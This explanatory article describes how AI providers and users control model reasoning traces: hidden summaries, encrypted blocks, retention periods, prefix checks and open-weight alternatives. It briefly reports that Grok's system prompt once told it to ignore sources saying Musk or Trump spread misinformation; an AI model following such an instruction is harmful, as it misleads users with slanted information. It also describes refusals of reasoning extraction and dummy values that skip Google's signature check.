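# Who may inspect, edit or discard AI reasoning: control by users and by providers

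## What is AI reasoning, and which parties want control of it?

An AI reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of writing to continue a passage piece by piece. A reasoning model is a language model trained to do scratch work first, such as restating the question, trying an approach, checking a result or starting again. The companies that run the leading models now withhold most of this text from their customers, who still pay for it and often store a copy they cannot read. Who may read, keep, change or discard the text therefore matters in practice to people who build software on these models, people who use that software and people affected by its decisions.

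A model writes text in pieces called tokens. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's family of models, which makes it a short word or a fragment of a longer one. While generating each token, the model can refer back to those already in its context window, a kind of working memory for the conversation. Scratch work helps because the model can build on the intermediate results it has written there, whereas a model that has to answer at once must get the whole problem right on the first pass.

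The gains can be large. OpenAI introduced the reasoning model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and reported that it averaged 74% on a hard American school mathematics exam with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for its earlier model, GPT-4o. Some of that gap comes from o1's extra training, but o1 also did better the longer it worked on a problem. The scratch work can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's current guide for developers. At Anthropic's ratio, 20,000 tokens would be about 12,000 words, though the answer itself might fill only one line.

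There is nothing exotic about the text itself. The programmer Armin Ronacher makes this point in *What Is Reasoning* (2026), using the format of gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The model first produces a special token that opens an "analysis" channel and writes its working there in ordinary words. Then it opens a "final" channel and writes the answer. Software around the model watches for these markers and sends the two stretches of text to different places. Hiding the reasoning is therefore a decision about routing, which the company running the model makes after the model has already written the words. (Whether those words truly reflect what produced the answer is another matter.)

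### One request from start to finish

Most software reaches a model through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to the company's servers and receive responses. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to its reasoning feature, gives an example in which a developer's program asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both exactly. The program also limits the length of the output and requests a readable summary of the reasoning.

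On Anthropic's servers the model writes its reasoning in full. Nobody outside the company sees this version. A different model then condenses it, and the condensed version travels to the developer's program in fragments. It describes Euclid's method, in which one divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder and repeats:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

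The last remainder before zero is 21. A long string of meaningless-looking characters follows this summary, in a field that Anthropic calls the signature. The final part is the answer, a single sentence that gives the divisor as 21.

The developer now has a summary, a string and an answer. If the program had not requested a summary, the summary field would have come back empty, which is the default on Anthropic's newer models. The price would have been the same, because Anthropic charges for every token of the full reasoning. The number of tokens billed therefore does not match the amount of text the developer sees.

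The developer decides what the end user sees. A tutoring app might display the three lines of division, while a calculator might print only "21". Anthropic suggests omitting the summary when a product does not show it, because the answer then starts to appear sooner.

Anthropic has the full reasoning in readable form while the model is working, and can later decrypt the encrypted string it sent to the customer. How long it keeps its own copy depends on the contract. For organisations with a zero-data-retention arrangement, Anthropic stores nothing from the exchange after returning the response, according to its *Building with extended thinking*. The only remaining copy of the reasoning is then on the customer's machine, in a form the customer can't read.

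The arithmetic question takes one request, but many tasks take more because the model needs something from outside. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model can't check the weather itself, so it writes a tool call, which is a structured request for the developer's software to run a function named get_weather. The software runs the function and sends the result (20°C and sunny) back through the API, and the model finishes its reply. The user sees one turn, a question and an answer, but the developer's program made two requests. The second had to include the reasoning from the first so that the model could continue from where it had stopped.

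### Three versions of the same reasoning

That string of characters is easy to overlook, but much of the dispute over control depends on it. The examples above include three versions of the reasoning, each with a different purpose.

The raw trace is the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it. It is the version that shapes the answer.

The reasoning summary is a shorter account of the model's reasoning, written for human readers. The model does not use it in its work, and at Anthropic the model doing the reasoning never receives it. A summary can be longer than the answer. In a sample from OpenAI's guide, the answer to a question about the capital of France is six words long, while the summary is more than seventy.

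The encrypted block is a copy of the raw trace that the developer's software stores and sends back, but that only the company running the model can read. Anthropic calls its encrypted block a "signature", and OpenAI has an equivalent. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that companies send customers this unreadable copy because they may not keep the original for long. Many API conversations do not run as continuous sessions on the server. The customer's program sends the transcript with each request, and the model can continue its earlier reasoning only if the program sends that reasoning too.

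This machinery isn't strictly necessary. The Chinese company DeepSeek returns the raw trace as plain text. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* gives an example in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model first writes that it needs tomorrow's date and calls a tool that returns today's date. It then works out that tomorrow is 20 April 2026 and calls a second tool for the forecast. On the third request, it notes that the forecast has arrived and writes its reply. The developer can read each of these steps, and the software sends the same text back with the next request. DeepSeek thus uses one field for both people and the model, while Anthropic and OpenAI provide a summary for people and a locked copy for the model.

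### Who has a stake

The provider is the company that runs the model and sets the terms of access. The developer builds a product on the model, and the end user uses that product. These roles often overlap. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer their own apps, so they are developers as well as providers. A programmer who writes a script for personal use is both developer and end user.

Two other parties are less directly involved. One is the person a decision affects, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer has run through a screening product. This person may never use the software or know which model it runs on, yet may have the most to lose from bad reasoning. The other is the outside inspector, such as an auditor, regulator, court or independent safety researcher. Inspectors have no product to fix and mainly want to check what a provider or developer says about a system, which is hard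 to do when that same company has selected or condensed the material they see.

Developers and end users can have sharply different interests, even though both are easily grouped as "users" in contrast to the provider.

When Google replaced the raw reasoning traces of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in 2025, VentureBeat reported a fierce backlash from developers who had relied on the traces to find out where a prompt or a chain of automated steps had gone wrong. One said it was no longer possible to diagnose problems accurately. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in *Massive Regression*, the thread on Google's own forum where many of the complaints appeared. He accepted that developers had real uses for raw traces, but thought summaries were an improvement for the Gemini consumer app because only a very small percentage of its users would ever read the model's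 thoughts. He gave no figure, and he was defending his employer's decision. Still, it is plausible that people asking the app everyday questions prefer a summary, while developers fixing a broken product want the full trace.

End users may want to see things that the company behind a product would rather keep private. In February 2025, users of X noticed that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. Grok's users had an obvious interest in knowing about that instruction. Developers routinely give models instructions that end users do not see, and a model may well refer to them as it reasons. A developer can therefore have a reason to want the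 reasoning trace for debugging and a reason to keep it from customers.

### Four powers

"Control" of reasoning also covers several powers. Inspecting a trace means reading it, and storing it means keeping a copy. Editing it means changing the text so that the model continues from the changed version, and discarding it means removing it so that the model continues without it. In practice, a developer can have one of these powers without the others, though people often argue as if they always came together.

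The developer who asked about 1071 and 462 can store the encrypted block for as long as they like, but can inspect only the summary. They can't edit the block, because Anthropic's servers check it and reject it if it has changed. They can usually discard it. If the user's next question is about something else, the program can leave the old reasoning out. But in the middle of a tool call, as in the Paris example, the program has to send the complete reasoning back.

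DeepSeek's customers can read all of the model's reasoning but are not always free to discard it. If a program uses tools and doesn't send the reasoning back, DeepSeek's API returns an error. Permission to read reasoning is separate from permission to discard it, and a provider can grant either one alone.

Discarding reasoning can mean removing it from the model's context window, which a developer might want in order to save money or clear out a muddled line of thought. It can also mean deleting every copy, which is what an end user worried about privacy wants. Doing one doesn't automatically do the other. For instance, OpenAI's servers drop earlier reasoning from a conversation if the developer switches to a different family of models, but the encrypted block remains on the developer's disk.

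A person holds all four powers most fully when they run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, on their own hardware. The trace is then ordinary text in their own files.

### How the leading providers came to hide the text

OpenAI launched o1 on 12 September 2024 with a model-written summary in place of the raw reasoning trace, citing user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to keep the option of monitoring the reasoning. By contrast, DeepSeek's preview of R1 displayed the reasoning steps, as *Reasoning Revealed* noted at the time. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released the full model for anyone to download and allowed people to train other models on its output. The next month, *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) announced that Anthropic would show Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thought process "in raw form", apart from rare passages it judged potentially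 harmful. Anthropic called this a research preview and said it would reconsider the decision for later models. Google had already removed raw traces from the Gemini API, and in 2025 it also removed them from AI Studio, its workbench for developers. Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, describing the move as a way to preserve visibility while better securing its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). The change was modest at first, since Anthropic said that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need condensing, and customers who wanted raw traces could ask its sales team. By November 2026, its guide for developers stated that no display setting returns the raw trace. OpenAI still withholds the raw reasoning of the models it sells through its API, but its downloadable gpt-oss models provide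 the full chain of thought.

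## What can users see, keep, edit and delete at each provider today?

As of late 2026, API customers of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI cannot read the raw traces of the newest models. All four companies offer a summary instead, along with an encrypted block. Their rules on storing, editing and discarding reasoning differ more, and they change quickly. In June 2026, xAI still let developers switch reasoning off on Grok 4.3. By November, every later Grok model in its guide reasoned whether the developer wanted it to or not. (xAI's documentation now calls the company SpaceXSI, though its API and console keep the old name.)

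The table covers developers who use an API and people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Each entry gives the month of the documentation, except in the last row, where it gives the month of the situation described.

| | Inspect | Store | Edit | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Nov 2026: summary only | Nov 2026: encrypted block | Nov 2026: no | Nov 2026: yes between turns, but not during a tool call |
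| OpenAI API | Nov 2026: summary only, on request | Nov 2026: encrypted block, if OpenAI does not store the response | Nov 2026: no | Nov 2026: yes for earlier turns, through a setting on some models |
| Google API | Sept 2026: summary only, on request | Sept 2026: encrypted block | Sept 2026: no | Aug 2026: older interface, yes outside tool calls. Sept 2026: newer interface, no if the developer manages the history |
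| xAI API | Nov 2026: summary only, on Grok 4.7 | Nov 2026: encrypted block | Nov 2026: no | Oct 2026: developer can delete a stored response |
| DeepSeek API | Apr 2026: raw trace | Apr 2026: plain text | Apr 2026: text is editable on the developer's side | Apr 2026: not when using tools |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | Dec 2026: raw trace | Dec 2026: plain text | Dec 2026: yes | Dec 2026: yes |

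### What a developer can read

Anthropic has a display setting with three values, none of which returns the raw trace. "Summarized" returns the readable summary, and "omitted" returns an empty field in its place. "Updates", which is still in beta, suits products in which the model uses tools on a long job. It hides the reasoning but shows a short progress note before some of the tool calls. In Anthropic's example, a user asks why a login test fails after an hour, and the setting returns a note that the program never refreshes an expired token and that the model is about to edit the relevant file. This note is condensed from a longer one that the developer can't read.

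Whether reasoning summaries appear by default depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models include them unless the developer turns them off. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 models omit them unless the developer requests them. A developer who switches from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 and changes nothing else will therefore stop receiving summaries. The older models also give more detail in the first few lines of a summary, which Anthropic considers particularly helpful for refining prompts.

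Asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer may not work either. On six models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, a request that tries to draw out the internal reasoning may end in a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction", which lets the developer's software distinguish it from other refusals. This restriction is awkward for products such as tutoring software, which have good reason to ask for an explanation of an answer but mustn't appear to be asking for the model's private reasoning.

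OpenAI provides summaries of a model's reasoning only when a developer requests them. The developer can ask for a particular style or set the summary option to "auto", which selects the most detailed version available for that model. For the latest models, the developer's organisation may first have to complete OpenAI's verification process, so some customers can pay to use a reasoning model before they qualify to see even a summary of its reasoning.

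Google also leaves summaries off by default. Its *Gemini thinking* warns developers that some reasoning will come without a summary even when they ask for one, because the task was too simple or the reasoning involved images. In June 2026, an earlier edition of *Gemini thinking* listed summaries as available to both free and paying API customers.

Reasoning summaries can vary in how much detail they include. In an example from SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, Grok 4.7 calculates how fast a projectile launched from a cliff hits the ground, and the summary includes the choice of method, the equations, the arithmetic and a check on why the launch angle doesn't matter. But a developer can't tell from a summary what the summarising model left out. The best available clue is the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI, Google and xAI all report. In one of Google's examples, the model used 297 tokens for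 reasoning and 171 for output. If a model uses 20,000 tokens for reasoning and the summary is a paragraph long, the developer knows that a lot is missing but not whether any of it was important.

Developers once had a simpler way to avoid hidden reasoning, which was to turn reasoning off. That option has mostly gone from the strongest models:

- Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and all its Fable and Mythos models reject requests to disable thinking. Sonnet 5.5 rejects them too, but has a setting that skips the reasoning before an answer and leaves only progress notes between tool calls. Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 allow thinking to be off except at the two highest levels of effort, a setting for how much work the model puts in. Sonnet 5 still has an ordinary off switch.
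- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept "none" as a level of reasoning effort.
- Google provides no off switch for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.6 Flash has a "minimal" level at which the model will usually do little or no reasoning, but the lowest level for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash is "low".
- xAI's Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 always reason.

A developer who dislikes hidden reasoning can ask these models to do less of it, or choose an older or smaller model.

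### Who keeps a copy, and for how long

A developer can store the conversation themselves or let the provider store it. OpenAI stores it by default. The developer's next request contains the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers retrieve the earlier messages and reasoning. If the developer sets "store" to false, OpenAI instead sends back the reasoning as an encrypted block.

OpenAI keeps a stored response for 30 days by default, according to documentation that a developer quoted in *Data retention for model response*, a thread on the company's forum. The 30-day limit does not apply if a developer attaches the response to a "conversation object", OpenAI's container for a continuing chat.

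Even when "store" is set to false, OpenAI keeps logs to detect abuse, by default for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Avoiding this requires zero data retention, an arrangement for eligible API customers. OpenAI promises these customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

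Google's retention periods are longer. In June 2026, Google stored exchanges through its newer interface, the Interactions API, for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. The stored record includes the model's reasoning steps. In July, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), an outside log of changes to Google's documentation, recorded that paying customers could choose 7, 14, 28 or 55 days. According to Google's *Logs and datasets*, developers can also save logs to a dataset, where they don't expire.

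Google is also storing more by default. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, logging is on for the Interactions API and, in projects created from 26 October 2026, for the older Generate Content API. These logs are private to the developer's project, and the project's owner can turn logging off.

xAI stores responses and reasoning for 30 days by default, as described in SpaceXSI's *Generate Text*. Grok 4.7 also returns an encrypted block with every reply through xAI's main API. There is a catch. If the developer explicitly requests the block, xAI does not store the reasoning trace on its servers. If the block arrives merely because that is the default, xAI may store the trace as well. Two developers can receive what looks like the same response while xAI holds a copy of only one developer's reasoning.

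SpaceXSI's *Security* describes a further store that keeps requests and responses for 30 days so that suspected abuse can be investigated. A team administrator can avoid this by switching on zero data retention where xAI offers it, but this applies to the whole team and disables features that depend on stored data, including file uploads and discounted batch processing. xAI advises most customers against using zero data retention. Every response carries a label showing whether it was active, which the developer's software can check.

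Anthropic also offers zero data retention, but the terms vary by model. Since June 2026 it has required businesses using Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, even if they otherwise have a zero-retention arrangement. In August it said it would soften the rule by letting eligible companies store the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging on this issue. The difference could determine which model a hospital or law firm can use.

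### What a developer can change

None of the four providers lets developers edit the model's reasoning. Developers have to send the encrypted block back exactly as they received it. If a developer adds text to the empty summary field that Anthropic returns under "omitted", Anthropic's servers ignore it and decrypt the original reasoning.

Anthropic has also ended prefill, in which a developer writes the opening of the model's answer and the model continues from it. Developers could supply the first curly bracket to get data in a format that software could read, without a friendly sentence at the start. They could also steer an argument by writing its first step. Earlier Claude models already rejected prefill while thinking was on, and Claude 4.6 and later models reject it in all cases.

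Developers can still rewrite the material around the reasoning, such as their own instructions or the result of an earlier tool call, but this can make the reasoning unusable. Seven recent Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onward have a prefix check, which tests whether anything before an encrypted block has changed. If something has, a request to Anthropic may fail with an error, while OpenAI removes the affected reasoning and explains why in its response. OpenAI is less strict about deletion, since removing a whole message without altering the others does not by itself count as a change.

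Gemini 3 normally requires developers to send back the encrypted block that came with a tool call, which Google calls a thought signature. A developer who switches to Gemini in the middle of a task may have tool calls from another company's model, which have no Google signature. Google's *Thought signatures* provides two dummy values for this situation, one of which is "context_engineering_is_the_way_to_go". Either makes Google's servers skip the signature check. Google strongly discourages using them where a developer can avoid it. They allow a developer to insert a tool call that Gemini never made, but not to rewrite reasoning that Gemini produced.

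### What a developer can discard

Anthropic's clear_thinking_20251015 setting gives developers the most precise control over old reasoning. Suppose a customer-service chat with Claude Opus 5.5 has reached its tenth turn and the developer's software has sent back all the earlier blocks. By default, the model can use its reasoning from every turn. If the developer turns on the setting and keeps three turns, the model has its reasoning from turns eight and nine and from the turn in progress. If the developer turns on the setting without choosing a number, it keeps only the turn in progress, and the reasoning from all nine earlier turns is removed.

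Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears the reasoning on the company's servers just before the conversation reaches the model, leaving the developer's copy intact. The setting can save space and remove distractions, but its effect on the quality of the work depends on the task.

OpenAI gives developers a broader choice. On models that support it, they can let the model access reasoning from all available turns or only from the current turn. Models before GPT-5.6 default to the current turn, while GPT-5.6 models default to all turns. Similarly, earlier Claude models dropped old reasoning automatically, while Anthropic's recent ones keep it. As a result, unless developers intervene, more of what shapes a long conversation is text they can't read.

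Google's rules depend on the interface. With the older one, a developer must return thought signatures during a tool call but may omit them afterwards, though this may reduce performance. With the newer one, a developer who manages the conversation history must always return every block unmodified. If Google manages the history, its servers handle the blocks for the developer.

xAI adds another object that developers can store but not read. Its API can replace a long conversation with a single encrypted item, a process called compaction. xAI's *Context Compaction* tells developers not to edit or prune the result. The developer can throw the item away and start again from the original messages, provided they kept them, but can't remove one outdated fact from inside it.

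Google and xAI both let developers delete a stored exchange from their servers by giving its ID. Google says this is impossible without the ID, so a developer who loses it has to wait for the retention period to end. If a customer asks a company to erase everything about a conversation, the company may also have to delete the encrypted blocks on its own disks.

### What someone using a chat app can do

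People who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok through the provider's own app have few of these choices. The app manages the conversation, so users never handle an encrypted block or decide how many turns of reasoning to keep. They can read only the reasoning the app displays. Their main control is over the whole conversation, which they can delete or, in some cases, start in a private mode.

Users' control over their conversations depends on their type of account. In its 2025 response to The New York Times's demands for data, OpenAI said that individual users control whether the company keeps their conversations on ChatGPT Team, while workspace administrators decide on ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. On all three plans, OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible companies using its API, but Axios reported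 in August 2026 that it is not available to people on the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans.

Users of personal Gemini accounts can choose to keep their history for 3, 18 or 36 months, with 18 months a common default, according to the vendor Magic Mirror Security, whose page is weaker evidence than Google's own terms. Even the shortest period is longer than the 55 days for which Google stores a paying developer's exchanges by default.

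Grok's app offers private chats, but not in Build mode, where people use the model to create and publish apps. xAI keeps Build mode chats and sessions so that users can return to their projects. If the "improve the model" option is on, xAI may also use them to improve its products and models.

### What changes when people run the model themselves

People who run an open-weight model on their own machine can do things that no setting at the four providers allows. Suppose the model writes, in the earlier divisor problem, that 462 = 3 × 147 + 12, when the remainder should be 21. The user can stop the model, correct the number in its reasoning and let it continue from there. They can also write the first few lines of reasoning themselves, move the trace to another model, and keep the trace for as long as they like or delete it at any time.

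Users get these powers by running the model themselves, and a permissive licence doesn't guarantee them. For instance, DeepSeek's API requires earlier reasoning to be sent back when tools are in use. A person running DeepSeek's model at home could drop that rule, because they control the software that prepares the model's input. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company still has a provider, with its own logs and rules.

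The main practical obstacle is memory, because a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to be available to the processor while the model runs. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025. The smaller has about 21 billion parameters and can run in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The larger has about 117 billion and fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre card, because OpenAI stores most of its parameters at roughly half a byte each.

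Larger models need much more memory. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, and the model needs more memory to run, so a server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards is about the minimum for running it at full speed. DeepSeek's R1 has fewer parameters, about 671 billion, but DeepSeek released them at around one byte each, so the original version needs even more memory. People can compress such models further, usually with some loss of quality, or run them slowly on cheaper equipment.

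The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones, and those that fit on a laptop are further behind. The gap is wider for someone who wants to read the reasoning of an OpenAI model, since gpt-oss dates from August 2025 and the company now sells GPT-6.2 through its API. Using the older model may make little difference for checking routine invoices, but a developer working on a hard software problem may have to choose between a model whose reasoning they can read and correct and one that is more likely to solve the problem.

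## How does a provider keep reasoning secret when the user's own computer stores it?

The provider encrypts the reasoning before sending it and keeps the key. This solves only part of the problem, because the provider's servers have to decrypt the encrypted block whenever the customer sends it back. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore tightened their rules on when they accept a block, including which conversation, model and account it may come from.

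### Why the customer holds the block

Engineers call a service "stateful" if its own servers keep the conversation, and "stateless" if the customer's program has to send the whole conversation with every request.

Anthropic's *Messages*, the reference page for its main API, describes "stateless multi-turn conversations", in which the developer's program resends the conversation with each request. By the tenth turn of a chat with Claude, the program is sending back nine earlier questions, nine answers and the reasoning that went with them. OpenAI lets developers either store the conversation themselves or leave it on OpenAI's servers. When developers store it, OpenAI now includes the encrypted reasoning in its responses by default; developers used to have to request it.

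When a conversation is resent, the model doesn't have to process all of it again. OpenAI saves the model's intermediate calculations for the start of the conversation, known as the prefix, and reuses them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. On GPT-6.2, reused tokens cost a twentieth of the ordinary input price. Changing one word loses the discount from that point on, so developers had a reason to leave old messages alone even before providers began to enforce it.

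Under zero data retention, the customer has to store the model's reasoning because the provider can't. Suppose a law firm has promised its clients that no supplier will keep their documents, and it asks a model to review a contract. Halfway through, the model calls a tool to look up a statute. When the result comes back, the model needs its earlier reasoning, which may quote the contract at length. The provider can't keep that reasoning without breaking its zero-retention promise, so it gives the firm an encrypted copy to send back with the result. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that for organisations with zero data retention, the API treats the "store" setting as false, and the developer returns the encrypted reasoning with the rest of the conversation.

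Plain text would work just as well for the law firm, and DeepSeek uses it. The customer holds the reasoning because the service is stateless, but the provider encrypts it so that the customer can't read it.

### From the server to the customer's disk and back

In the law firm's case, the round trip goes like this:

1. The model writes its reasoning on the provider's servers and decides to look up the statute.
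2. The server encrypts the raw trace, adds a tag that will reveal any tampering, and sends the resulting block to the firm along with the tool call.
3. The firm's program stores the block, looks up the statute, and sends the whole conversation back with the result.
4. The server checks the tag. If anyone has altered the encrypted contents, it rejects the request.
5. The server decrypts the block and puts the raw trace back in its original place in the conversation. The model reads it there and carries on.

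Cryptographers call the method in steps 2 and 4 authenticated encryption. Ordinary encryption uses a secret key to turn text into what look like random characters that only someone with the key can turn back. With some common methods, though, a person who can't read a message can still change a character in the scrambled text and so change the matching character in the original, perhaps from a 1 to a 9. To detect such changes, the server calculates the tag, a short string, from the scrambled text and a secret key. When the block returns, the server repeats the calculation, and if the text has changed even slightly, the result won't match the tag. Nobody without the key can work out a new tag that matches the altered text.

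According to Anthropic's guide, the "signature" field of a reasoning block contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic says the server decrypts it to rebuild the model's input, and the API uses it to verify that Claude produced the block. When Anthropic redacts a passage of reasoning on safety grounds, the developer receives only encrypted data and has to return it like any other block. Google compares its encrypted blocks to a "save state" that lets the model resume its reasoning after a tool finishes.

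Matthew Green examined the blocks in May 2026. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, he inferred that both Anthropic and OpenAI used authenticated encryption, because a block grew with the amount of reasoning and any change to its encrypted contents produced an error. He guessed that OpenAI's format followed Fernet, a published recipe for encrypted tokens. Anthropic's "signature" didn't appear to contain a digital signature. He also concluded that each company was probably using a single key to protect every customer's reasoning. He deduced all this from how the APIs behaved, and both companies have changed their rules since, so the point about keys in particular may be out of date.

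Green also found that earlier blocks could be reused outside their original conversation. A valid tag proves that the provider made the block and nobody has altered it, but not that the block belongs where the customer has put it. Green urged both companies to tie reasoning to its session and account. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in reusing blocks. Within months it was restricting reuse, which it said was mainly to make distillation harder.

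### What Anthropic ties a block to

Anthropic calls the new arrangement "preserved thinking". It ties a block to the conversation before it, to the model that produced it and, for some models, to the customer's account. The table takes its dates from Anthropic's customer notice, *Preserved thinking*, and its rules from the company's developer guides for the Claude API. Some cloud platforms let fewer models read each other's blocks.

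| Model that made the block | Accounts that must leave the earlier conversation unchanged | Other models that can read the block | Tied to the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Each other | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | No |
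| Sonnet 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Yes |

The developer guides also list Mythos 5.1 among the models with preserved thinking, but the notice gives no account date for it.

The prefix check covers the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the definitions of any tools, and every earlier message. On Opus 5.5, it applies automatically only to accounts opened since a cut-off date, so two developers can run identical code and get different results because one opened an account in July and the other in September. Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. Older accounts can opt in on Opus 5.5, but the check is mandatory for them on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

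Even if the server keeps no record of a conversation, it can use the block to detect changes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one comma produces a different fingerprint. A provider can seal a fingerprint of the earlier conversation inside the block, then compare it with a fingerprint of the conversation sent with the next request. When a check fails, Anthropic's error message usually names the part that changed, such as the system prompt or the list of tools. So if Anthropic uses fingerprints, it probably takes several, covering different parts of the conversation.

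A more capable model can generally read a less capable model's reasoning, but not the reverse. A developer who switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 on the Claude API keeps the earlier reasoning, but switching the other way makes it unavailable while Opus is answering. One exception is that Fable 5.1 can't read reasoning blocks from Sonnet 5.5. The rule also applies to older models without a prefix check. For instance, Opus 4.8 can't read blocks from Opus 5.

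If the new model can't read a reasoning block, the API leaves the block out of that request without returning an error or charging for it. As long as the developer keeps sending the whole conversation, the original model can read its own blocks again when the developer switches back to it. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* therefore tells developers not to strip out reasoning when they switch models. A switch can also happen without the developer choosing it, as when a Claude model refuses a request and a permitted fallback model takes over. The fallback can't read the first model's reasoning and has to answer without it.

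"Account" means the customer's organisation on the Claude API, the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and the Google Cloud project on the version of Claude that Google manages. Anthropic automatically links accounts under the same parent organisation, so two departments of one company can often share a transcript with its reasoning intact. If the transcript comes from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and continues without it.

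Anthropic gives privacy as one reason for this rule. Reasoning blocks can contain private information, and because they are unreadable, a person looking over a transcript wouldn't notice it. If a stranger's account could use the blocks, someone who posts a transcript in a bug report could expose far more than they realise. The rule also makes it harder for distillers to move their collected transcripts to a new account after a ban. On its newer models, Anthropic can also leave out blocks from another account that is no longer in good standing.

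### The equivalent rules at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has similar rules and adds one about the end user. Developers can give each person who uses their product a "safety identifier", and from GPT-6.2 onward OpenAI removes reasoning if the request that reuses it has a different identifier from the request that created it. For example, if two colleagues in a shared workspace take turns questioning the same assistant, and the product sends each person's own identifier, the assistant loses the reasoning from one colleague's turn when the other takes over. The same happens if the product sends an identifier with one request and omits it from the next.

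OpenAI's rule on switching models is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. When a user moves to a more capable model, OpenAI keeps the reasoning only if both models are in the same family, whereas Fable 5.2 can read blocks from several older generations of Claude. OpenAI also removes reasoning that comes from another organisation, or from a different workspace under a different user. The request still goes through in all these cases, as it does when a block fails OpenAI's prefix check.

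Google's rules for Gemini 3 deal mainly with missing blocks. In one example, a user asks the model to check flight AA100 and book a taxi if the flight is late. The model's request for the flight status comes with one encrypted block, and its request for the taxi comes with another. When the developer's software reports that the taxi is booked, it has to send both blocks back. If either is missing, Google returns an error. The position of a block matters too, so developers mustn't merge a message part that has a block with a part that doesn't.

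### What happens when a developer changes one instruction

Suppose a bicycle shop runs a customer-service assistant on Claude Opus 5.5, using an account it opened in October 2026. The system prompt allows returns within 30 days.

In turn one, a customer asks to return a helmet bought five weeks ago. Claude produces reasoning block A and says no. In turn two, the customer asks about an exchange, and Claude produces reasoning block B and answers. The shop then extends its returns period for the holidays, and its software changes "30" to "60" in the system prompt. The customer asks a third question.

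The shop's third request contains the new system prompt, question one, block A, answer one, question two, block B, answer two and question three, in that order. The system prompt comes before both blocks, so both fail the prefix check, even though the shop changed only one digit and none of the customer's messages. Other changes would have had different effects:

| Change before turn three | Block A | Block B |
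|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Fails | Fails |
| Edit the customer's first question | Fails | Fails |
| Edit Claude's first answer | Passes | Fails |
| Edit the customer's second question | Passes | Fails |
| Add a new instruction after turn two | Passes | Passes |

By default the shop gets an error, and the customer gets no reply until the software handles it. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* reproduces the error message, which says the block "is bound to a different conversation". Sending the same request again doesn't help. The shop could restore the old system prompt, or remove both blocks and try again.

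The shop can instead tell the API in advance to drop any block that fails. Claude then answers from the visible conversation and the new 60-day rule, and the response lists the two dropped blocks. The customer may notice nothing except a slower reply. Dropping the reasoning might help here, since Claude worked out both earlier answers under a rule that no longer applies. But in a long programming job, Claude might have to repeat a lot of analysis. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase the number of output tokens, and recommends it only as a stopgap.

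The edit also means that, after turn three, no version of the system prompt matches all three reasoning blocks. Claude's reasoning in that turn produces block C, which matches only a conversation with the 60-day prompt. If the shop restores the 30-day wording after the holidays, blocks A and B match again but block C fails.

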